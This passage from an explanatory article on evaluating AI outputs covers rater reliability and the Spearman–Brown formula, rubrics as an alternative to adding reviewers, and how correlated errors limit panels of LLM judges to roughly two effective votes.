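When k raters score an item and someone averages their scores, independent errors partly cancel and the error variance falls to E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore T / (T + E/k). In terms of R, this becomes the Spearman–Brown formula:

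R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

| Reliability of one rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2 |

A reliability of 0.8 is a conventional target, and low-stakes decisions may not need it. The usual panel of three raters reaches it only if a single rater's reliability is at least about 0.57.

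The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable, as if drawn from one pool, with errors of about the same size. It also assumes that their errors are independent, because an error that everyone makes does not cancel, and the formula counts it as agreement. This is a particular worry with AI judges, which may share their mistakes. Finally, the formula assumes that each item has one underlying score that all the raters are trying to estimate, which is the most doubtful assumption on an ill-structured task.

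Reliability also depends on the outputs being rated. If they are all about equally good, T is small, and even careful raters will look unreliable. An organiser who measures reliability on a mix of excellent and terrible outputs will choose too small a panel for outputs of similar quality.

### How much raters agree about AI outputs

Agreement varies enormously between tasks. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, measured human agreement on 20 datasets before testing whether AI models could replace one of the human raters. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. The last column below puts a selection of their values into the Spearman–Brown formula as if alpha were the reliability of one rater, which makes it only a rough guide:

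| What people judged | Alpha | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which object a small photograph shows | 0.88 | 1 |
| The quality of a summary | 0.60 | 3 |
| The ethics of a real-life anecdote | 0.38 | 7 |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 0.28 | 11 |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | 0.20 | 16 |
| Which of two AI images is better | 0.12 | 30 |
| Which of two synthetic voices is better | 0.01 | about 400 |

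The order largely follows the structure of the tasks. A photograph shows a definite object, but nobody can prove that one voice is nicer than another. The average preference of four hundred listeners might be stable, but that wouldn't make it the right answer.

Experts do not always agree with each other more than the public does. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then used a detailed rubric with eight factors. The reliability of a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the factor, and was 0.27 when the researchers pooled all the ratings. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to 0.52. At that rate, reaching 0.8 would take 11 psychiatrists. They disagreed more about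 answers to suicidal users, where the stakes are much higher, than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

By contrast, *VERA-MH* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who rated the safety of simulated mental-health conversations. Its developers had narrowed the rubric's questions and put them in a fixed order, so the clinicians had less to interpret. The low figures from the three psychiatrists therefore do not show that experts can never agree about such conversations.

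Medical diagnosis falls higher on the scale. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had five senior specialists score reports that AI models and physicians wrote on 60 real patients. The reliability of the five-person average ranged from 0.75 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis. These figures are far higher than the psychiatrists' partly because they are for a panel's average score. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.37 to 0.76 for one specialist.

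The specialists also agreed more about the AI reports than about the physicians' reports, probably because the AI reports varied more in quality. The panel's reliability on the choice of ingredients was 0.91 for AI reports and 0.67 for physicians'. One model gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis, and raters can easily agree that such a report is bad.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers score 200 film-recommendation dialogues on 18 qualities. The workers had only read the dialogues, not taken part in them. Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, and averaging about five raters raised the range to between 0.41 and 0.69. The dialogues were between two people, so ratings of AI recommenders might differ.

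A simpler model in the same paper put single-rater reliability at zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to some raters being stricter than others, but their main model also counts differences in strictness as error, so this does not fully explain why the two models' estimates differ. Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.14 to 0.28, supports the main model's higher estimates.

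### More outputs or more raters?

With a fixed number of ratings, an organiser can have many outputs rated once or a few outputs rated many times. To decide whether to accept one particular output, only ratings of that output help. Estimating a model's average quality is different. If every rating comes from a different person, and N outputs receive K ratings each, the variance of the average is

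T/N + E/(NK)

The budget fixes NK, so only the first term can change, and it is smallest with one rating per output. Dorner and Hardt reached a similar conclusion for comparisons with two possible verdicts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) summarises their work as showing that, with a large enough budget, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones.

When the same people rate all the outputs, a strict rater lowers every score, and rating more outputs doesn't correct this. If H is the variance in strictness between raters, the formula gains a third term, H/K, which shrinks only with more raters. For a total of B ratings, the best number of raters is √(BH/T). With 1,000 ratings and H a tenth of T, that means ten raters who each score 100 outputs.

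*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such habits on real ratings. In one of its datasets, the same 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from these ratings to simulate two AI models, one that behaved like the human raters and one that had 30% of its answers replaced at random. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to tell the two models apart reliably, and the best number of raters per conversation for that total.

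For a measure that compares the full spread of verdicts, such as whether a model reproduces a 60–40 split, the best number of raters was 40 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating. It rose to 100 when the analysis included each rater's habits across conversations. For a measure that compares only the most common verdict, the best number stayed at 40, though it took 5,000 ratings in total instead of 1,000. On a dataset of toxic comments, the best number rose from 9 to 20 for the spread of verdicts and stayed at one for the most common verdict.

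One hundred was the largest number of raters the researchers tried, so the true optimum may be higher. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, 100 people could rate only ten conversations. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but it would miss most of the ways a real chatbot can fail. The result also doesn't mean that every AI output needs 100 reviewers.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found, in simulations, that the best balance between more items and more raters per item depends on the measure. More raters per item helped with two measures based on error size, while more items helped with a count of how often one model beat the other.

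### Noise or a real difference of view?

All these calculations depend on what the disagreement means. The statisticians Dawid and Skene gave the classic method for treating it as error in 1979. They assumed that each item has one true label, which nobody sees directly, and that each rater has a personal pattern of mistakes. The method works in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional truth.
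2. Estimate how often, and in which direction, each rater departs from it.
3. Work out the truth again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first rejects an output and the other two accept it, a majority vote accepts it. But the output has an 80% chance of being bad, assuming good and bad outputs are equally common and the raters' errors are independent.

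In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled possible hate speech, and an expert then labelled 120 of the same items without seeing their answers. The expert agreed more with the crowd's majority label (kappa 0.73) than with individual workers (average kappa 0.65). Taking the majority label seems to have removed some of the workers' mistakes, though the expert could also have been wrong.

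The method's weakness is that it has no outside source of truth, so it estimates each rater's accuracy from their agreement with the others. A rater who consistently sees what the others miss will look unreliable, and the method will reduce that rater's influence.

Other researchers argue that much disagreement reflects real differences among people, which a majority label discards. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) and Plank (2022) for this view and uses the full distribution of human verdicts as its target.

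For example, one of the eight factors that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists scored was how well an answer set boundaries and made the AI's limits clear. Alpha for this factor was −0.20, because one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 while another spread scores between 3 and 5. In interviews, the first said that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The researchers conclude that an average of the two psychiatrists' scores would represent neither standard.

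This shows that the disagreement was not random. It is less clear that it reflects three schools of psychiatry, as the researchers suggest, because each school had only one representative. A rule on whether answers need an explicit reminder could also remove part of the disagreement. Any reader can check whether an answer contains one, so the difference in values is about whether to require it.

Asking raters to judge the same case again could help to separate chance errors from settled views, because a rater is less likely to repeat a slip. Few studies do this. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to medical questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Consistent differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and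 differences between the criteria for 15.8%. The other 82% was specific to individual cases, but no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of it was chance. In earlier work on breast biopsies, which the paper cites, pathologists who saw the same borderline sample again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Missing information also causes disagreement. A separate group of physicians had marked which questions lacked context or used ambiguous wording, and which involved genuine medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28% of the cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13% of those with genuine medical uncertainty, and 13% of those with neither. Perhaps medical uncertainty made no difference because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they do not know the medical answer. However, these categories explained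 only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Who should sit on the panel?

If disagreement is noise, the best panel consists of the most accurate raters, and their backgrounds matter only if they affect accuracy. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters needed. An organiser can give better raters more weight and stop adding people once the average is stable.

If disagreement reflects real differences, somebody has to decide whose views the panel should represent. Three psychiatrists may be the right people to judge clinical risk, but they cannot represent the users of a chatbot. A small panel also represents a divided population poorly. If 60% of people would accept an answer and 40% would reject it, a majority of three or five randomly chosen raters will reject it about a third of the time. The margin of error on the 60% is about 21 percentage points either way with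 20 raters and about 10 with 100.

A panel meant to reveal differences between groups needs enough raters from each. Five raters drawn from two groups include at best three from one and two from the other, too few to learn much about either group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos examined how many raters it takes to link disagreement to groups such as men and women. They found little improvement beyond about 20 raters per item, although only one family of datasets had enough raters to test this.

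They also found that race and gender helped explain disagreements among raters about toxic and hateful language, but most of the effects were small. The measured effect for African American raters even had opposite signs in two closely related datasets. Balancing a panel's demographics is therefore an uncertain way to ensure that it includes the relevant points of view.

A pooled result can still hide a problem with one group. Omar and colleagues tested AI models as raters by replacing one of three human verdicts with a model's and checking that agreement did not fall by more than a small margin. On the chatbot safety data, four models passed when the human raters came from the whole pool. When a model had to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only one did, and the other three failed among Latino raters. This result also calls for some caution, because a model that has to pass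 13 tests has more chances to fail one by accident.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) sorts the questions in its dataset by how well people agreed on them. Where agreement was high, as on whether an item was political (alpha 0.81), the researchers treat the majority label as the right answer. Where it was low, they keep the whole distribution of answers and measure how closely a model's probabilities match it. The same division would suit the review of a chatbot's advice. One accurate reviewer could check a statement about the law, while a broader panel rated the moral judgment. If the panel splits, whoever runs the system still has to choose a policy.

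### Agreement does not prove accuracy

Reliability limits how accurate a score can be. In the simple model behind the Spearman–Brown formula, a score's correlation with what it is meant to measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For a single rater with a reliability of 0.3, that limit is about 0.55. But high reliability does not guarantee accuracy, because raters can agree while measuring the wrong thing. Three reviewers who all prefer longer answers, for example, will give consistent scores that reflect length.

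Müller and colleagues found signs of this problem. The crowd workers' ratings of many of the 18 qualities rose and fell together, as if the workers had formed one general impression and based most of their ratings on it. Accuracy ratings were among the most reliable, but they may have reflected how much the workers liked the conversation. The researchers also did not compare the ratings with what the original participants had felt.

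The specialists in Xie and colleagues' experiment agreed closely and scored the best AI models above the physicians. But those models tended to prescribe more ingredients and higher total doses than the physicians, and sometimes proposed substances from protected animals. The experiment did not measure whether any patient would have recovered. Specialists with the same training can reliably recognise what their tradition considers a good prescription without showing that the prescription works.

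When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether agreement between raters goes along with accuracy. Omar and colleagues checked this with the photographs, whose contents were known. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method as substitutes for a human rater. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed their agreement test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test cannot detect a mistake that the model shares with the human raters.

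Agreement can fall when a review gets better. Five reviewers who all miss that a patch deletes users' files agree perfectly, but their agreement drops if one of them notices. An organiser who selects reviewers for consistency might then remove the one who found the fault.

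## Can a rubric do more than extra reviewers?

Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of their disagreements, while a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging an output, can remove some of the causes. Simon's house was ill structured as a whole, but its heating system had a clear requirement to meet. An organiser can likewise split a vague question into smaller ones that reviewers answer one at a time. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) borrows the terms "analytic" and "holistic" from education research. Raters score each criterion separately under an analytic rubric and give one overall judgment under a holistic rubric, which is faster but less informative.

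### Splitting up "how serious is this omission?"

Suppose an AI scribe leaves a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin out of a note. One doctor may think of the harm a wrong prescription could do, and another of how rarely anyone prescribes clindamycin. Fox and colleagues replaced the open question about severity with tests that a grader applies in order:

1. Would a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, the omission is critical.
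2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does the error materially weaken the note as a clinical record? If so, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

The rubric gives examples of each grade. For instance, a missing drug allergy is critical, while a missing remark that the patient lives alone is supporting if no immediate action depends on it. Graders who are torn between two grades must choose the lower. They still have to judge what a competent GP would plausibly do, but this is a narrower question than how serious the omission is.

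With this rubric, kappa between two AI graders was 0.66, compared with 0.18 without it, though the two figures come from different pairs of graders and different items. When Fox and colleagues repeated the original, harder comparison with the rubric, agreement was 0.50 to 0.56. The repeat largely removes the difference in items but not the difference in graders.

If kappa can stand in for the reliability of one grader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough way to compare a rubric with extra graders. Averaging about nine unguided graders with independent errors would raise reliability from 0.18 to 0.66, and five or six would raise it to between 0.50 and 0.56. However, much of the unguided disagreement was in one direction. One model graded 52 items as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical. A written threshold can bring two such graders into agreement, whereas averaging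 their grades only produces a threshold between theirs.

### Gains on other tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a system for evaluating AI health advice, from more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. Experts led by a physician developed the criteria while reviewing 4,000 real user queries, and a model selects the relevant ones for each query. The researchers compared its scores with those of six other experts. The intraclass correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.29 for an earlier evaluator based on broad principles. Kappa rose for every type of query:

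| Type of query | Broad principles | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Action plans | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Symptoms | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Explanations | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Agreement was highest on health data, probably because a rater can check an answer against the user's recorded measurements. The study compared two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the judgment into criteria.

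*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) studied the scoring of physics exams. Four instructors gave ten handwritten answers an overall score on each of six skills. They then scored ten different answers with a checklist that awarded points for particular steps. The reliability of the instructors' average score rose from 0.88 to 0.94. For partly right answers it rose from 0.28 to 0.89, but the 0.28 is based on only three answers, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Reliability had little room to rise for answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong.

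Some criteria stayed hard to score even with the checklist. The instructors' reliability was 0.93 on physics knowledge but only 0.60 on carrying out mathematical procedures, and it fell to between 0.43 and 0.46 when GPT-4o joined them as a fifth rater. This is probably because an early mistake in a calculation affects every later line, and graders differ on how much credit those lines deserve.

A rubric can also move disagreement from scoring to the choice of criteria. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked 20 clinicians to write rubrics for 823 clinical cases, with two working independently on each case. An AI model then used the rubrics to score notes from an AI scribe. When it applied the same rubric to the same note twice, the median difference between the two scores was zero.

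But the two clinicians' rubrics often ranked the notes differently. The median Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the version of the scribe. Ignoring ties, this means the two rubrics put 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The lowest figures came from later versions of the scribe, whose notes were mostly good and therefore hard to rank. The clinicians said that treatment plans, who had said what, and patients' emotions were the hardest to turn into criteria.

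### Which changes to a rubric help?

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics that two AI models used to score student essays and to rate how well AI answers followed instructions. They then compared the models' scores with existing human ratings.

Asking about each criterion in a separate call usually worked better than asking about all of them at once. On instruction-following, separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from a tau of 0.17 to 0.46. When asked all the questions together, the models answered "yes" too often, perhaps because an early impression influenced the later answers.

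Adding context and three scored examples raised GPT-4o's agreement on essays further, for instance from 0.45 to 0.55 on word choice. The same additions lowered agreement for the other model, Llama 3.1, on three of the five criteria for one essay question. When Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one fully correct physics answer as an example, its reliability on partly right answers fell from at least 0.77 to between −0.09 and 0.14. They suggest that the example made the model less sensitive to partial credit.

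Splitting a judgment into separate questions doesn't always beat asking for an overall score. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's overall score agreed with people at 0.54, compared with 0.46 for separate yes-or-no questions. Huynh and colleagues suggest this was because the method of combining the answers counted every instruction equally, so a response that got the topic wrong would lose as much as one that missed a formatting request. On essays, splitting helped GPT-4o mainly where the original holistic rubric was complicated.

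The wording of each criterion matters too. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) recommends that a criterion cover one aspect and state any fact the judge needs to check it. In the clinical example, a judge can check "records that the patient is allergic to clindamycin" by reading only the note, but to check "records the patient's allergies" the judge must first find out what they are.

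### Eight votes or one checklist?

We can use Fox and colleagues' costs to compare extra votes with a more structured check. Each score below is the share of note pairs in their test in which a judge rated the incomplete note lower. Chance would give 0.50.

A model that gave one yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was faithful and complete scored 0.54. Asking it eight times and combining the verdicts raised the score to 0.59 and cost 3.5 cents per note. Checking the note against a list of about 62 facts from the transcript scored 0.82 and cost 3 cents. Such a list is a rubric for one consultation, with each fact as a criterion.

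The 3 cents excludes the cost of drawing up the list, which is done once per consultation. A similar checklist method cost 9.4 cents per note with the list included, or 2.8 cents when several notes shared it, and scored 0.79 on a smaller set of pairs. So the checklist does better at about the same price if several notes can share a list, but it costs more if each consultation produces only one note.

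Neither method was good enough to use alone. The eight-vote check flagged 42% of the incomplete notes but also 32% of the complete ones. The 62-fact checklist flagged only 21% of the incomplete notes when false alarms were limited to 10%.

Reuse matters even more when people write the rubric. In Shah and colleagues' study, clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, which cost about $29.50. Each case produced 70 notes across seven versions of the scribe, so a rubric cost about 42 cents per note, or 15 seconds of a clinician's time. For a single note, the same $29.50 would pay for almost 18 minutes of a second clinician's time, which may well be a better use of the money.

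A model could write a rubric for about 2 cents. At first, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, but in the last three versions they agreed about as well or slightly better. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the improved notes, which lowered agreement among the clinicians' own rubrics.

### Can a rubric buy agreement by leaving out what matters?

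Graders can agree on a rubric's scores even when the rubric measures the wrong thing. If a rubric graded an omission by whether the missing sentence contained a number, two graders would agree almost every time, but they would class a missing allergy as trivial because the sentence had no number. *Autorubric* (2026) describes this as the difference between reliability and validity. Validity requires, among other things, that the criteria cover what they are supposed to measure.

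Job interviews let researchers test whether structure reduces validity, because interview scores can be compared with later performance. Structured interviews have consistently been more reliable than unstructured ones and better at predicting performance. In *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004) asked whether they predict better solely because they are more reliable. If so, averaging the scores from enough unstructured interviews would predict performance just as well, and extra interviewers could replace structure. They tested this hypothesis on four data sets and found mixed support.

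A poor rubric can make judgments worse. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that two experienced people struggled to compare AI answers when they had to follow low-quality rubrics written by a model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that using such a rubric can be worse than using none.

Even a rubric with sensible criteria may not determine which answer is better. If it lists safety and concision without ranking them, it can't decide between a safer answer and a more concise one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows that an AI judge may still choose the same answer as a person, which makes the rubric look more decisive than it is. In all 577 cases where a judge consistently chose a winner that the rubric did not support, it chose the answer that met more criteria, although it was not allowed to use this rule.

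Setting weights makes the trade-off explicit, but whoever designs the rubric still has to decide whether the balance is right. RubricsTree, for example, divides the weight of each branch equally among the items below it. If two branches have equal weight, a criterion in a branch of two counts five times as much as a criterion in a branch of ten.

Fox and colleagues' severity rubric may have led the AI graders to agree on a harsher standard than a doctor would use. One model family graded 64% of a set of items as critical with the rubric, compared with 51% without it. A physician on the research team later regraded ten facts that the team's system had flagged as critical and missing. The physician rated only one as critical when grading blind and six after reviewing the context, but considered all ten clinically important.

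### Finding what the rubric leaves out

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies legal tasks, points out that a judge cannot apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. One remedy is to test how complete the rubric is. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in consultations for which people had already written lists. In the 27 consultations whose lists passed an audit, the model found 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed. It also helped reveal 13 facts they had missed.

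This works because a transcript limits what the list has to contain. No comparable document lists every consideration relevant to a moral dilemma. A panel can vote on whether each proposed criterion is essential, a method that dates from 1975, but voting is better at removing unnecessary criteria than at finding missing ones.

Another remedy is to compare the rubric with its author's overall judgment. Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if it scored the clinician's favourite note above the least favourite in all three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The test can reveal that a rubric misses the author's reasons for preferring a note, but not that the author overlooked something.

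A general criterion such as "the note is complete" helps less when the judge is an AI model, because models are much better at confirming what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. When Fox and colleagues gave a model the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. It rose to 0.79 when they asked for a separate verdict on whether each fact was present.

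How those verdicts are combined also affects what the check catches. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes a note's average score. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and incomplete notes 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on that score caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

But the checklist was worse than ordinary AI judges at detecting added or altered statements, so those need a separate check. It also flagged none of the 57 notes in which the missing fact still appeared under another heading or in other words. Among real notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission but also 22% of those with no confirmed fault.

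Human reviewers may not share the models' particular difficulty with spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

A rubric can also show where extra reviewers would be most useful. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects. AI scores on all ten, combined with human views on three, predicted a paper's average review score almost as well as human views on all ten. Human views were most useful on aspects where the AI scores predicted them poorly and where they affected the final score. The result is probably optimistic, because an AI model extracted the human views from existing reviews. For clinical notes, a model might similarly check whether each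 fact is present, while doctors grade how much a missing one matters.

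## Do several AI judges amount to several opinions?

AI verdicts are cheap, so an organiser can easily collect nine or thirty of them. The extra verdicts add less when the judges make the same mistakes, and models trained on similar text by similar methods may share many.

### What independent votes would achieve

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides by majority between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, and the voters' errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters has the opposite effect, so a single voter is more accurate than a larger group.

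For example, if each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges, 84% with five and 90% with nine.

Correlation between the judges' errors reduces this gain. The correlation is 0 when one judge's error makes another's neither more nor less likely, and 1 when the two always err together. At a correlation of 1, nine judges are right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

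Between these extremes, the result depends on how the judges share errors. Suppose that eight of the nine judges copy the ninth on 39% of outputs, and all nine vote independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.39, and the majority is right 82% of the time. If instead some outputs are easy for every judge and others mislead every judge, the majority is right only about 74% of the time in a standard model with the same correlation.

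### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of votes. If *k* judges err equally often and every pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of the panel's average error is

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

where *v* is the variance of one judge's error. The average of *n* independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

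n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 amount to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation can exceed 2.56 effective votes.

| Error correlation | Three judges | Nine judges | Thirty judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
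| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The Spearman–Brown formula has the same denominator, but its *R* measures agreement between ratings, whereas *r* here measures shared errors.

The effective number describes how stable the panel's average is, not how accurate its majority vote is. In the two examples with a correlation of 0.39, both panels are worth about 2.2 votes, but their accuracy differs by eight percentage points.

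### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The models worked on language inference items from three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "two dogs run through a field" implies that some animals are outdoors, but not that they are chasing a rabbit. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the right answer. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally between low, medium and high human disagreement.

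Kohli also estimated how well nine independent judges would have done by simulating their votes. The simulation used the rates at which each judge gave each label for each correct answer, calculated separately for the three levels of human disagreement. For each item, it drew every judge's vote independently at those rates 10,000 times and took the majority each time.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
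|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the nine-judge panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that would be expected from independent judges.

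The panel beat its average member, which was right on about 68% of the MNLI items. So it had a weak group advantage there but almost no strong one, and on the other two datasets it was worse than its best member. Kohli identified the best judge from the same items used to score it, which slightly inflates that judge's measured accuracy. This could easily explain a gap of one or two points, but hardly the 6.5-point gap on SNLI.

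Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' answers more random all left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much either. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the average seven-judge panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

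Kohli estimates that people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on these datasets. The estimate comes from simulated panels, not real ones, with ten labels per item drawn from the pool of 100. The estimate also favours people, because the answer key is the majority label from the same pool, so a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer.

Forecasting shows a similar contrast, though it involves producing answers rather than checking them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

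### Can a better voting rule recover the loss?

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority vote. One of them, the Dawid–Skene method, gives more weight to judges that tend to agree with the others. It raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI but lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI.

Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the MNLI result by only 0.2 points. A third method used the correlations to choose weights that would cancel shared errors. It raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on a set of preference pairs, where a judge picks the better of two responses, but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat all three methods on every dataset except MNLI.

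No weighting can help when all the judges give the same wrong answer. But some of these wrong answers may be defensible readings. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the official answer. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

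### Larger panels and stronger judges

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* used 32 models on the same three datasets and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Changing which models were on the panel did more than adding models. The researchers tried every possible panel of five and seven models, and the panel of the most accurate individual models was never the best. Replacing one or two of those models with individually weaker ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors more varied. Because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, some of this gain might disappear on new ones.

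Better models do not seem to bring more independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same relation with accuracy in more recent models. They tested them on 400 preference pairs:

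| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the highest effective number of votes, but the panel of the three strongest models, which had the lowest, was more accurate. An organiser who chose only by this number would therefore have picked a less accurate panel. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. The same three frontier models reached only 68.0% as a panel, below their average individual accuracy.

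Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the high correlation among strong judges. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, but the key is wrong on 3% of the pairs. Both judges will usually disagree with the key on those pairs, so their measured error correlation will be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber those in the key.

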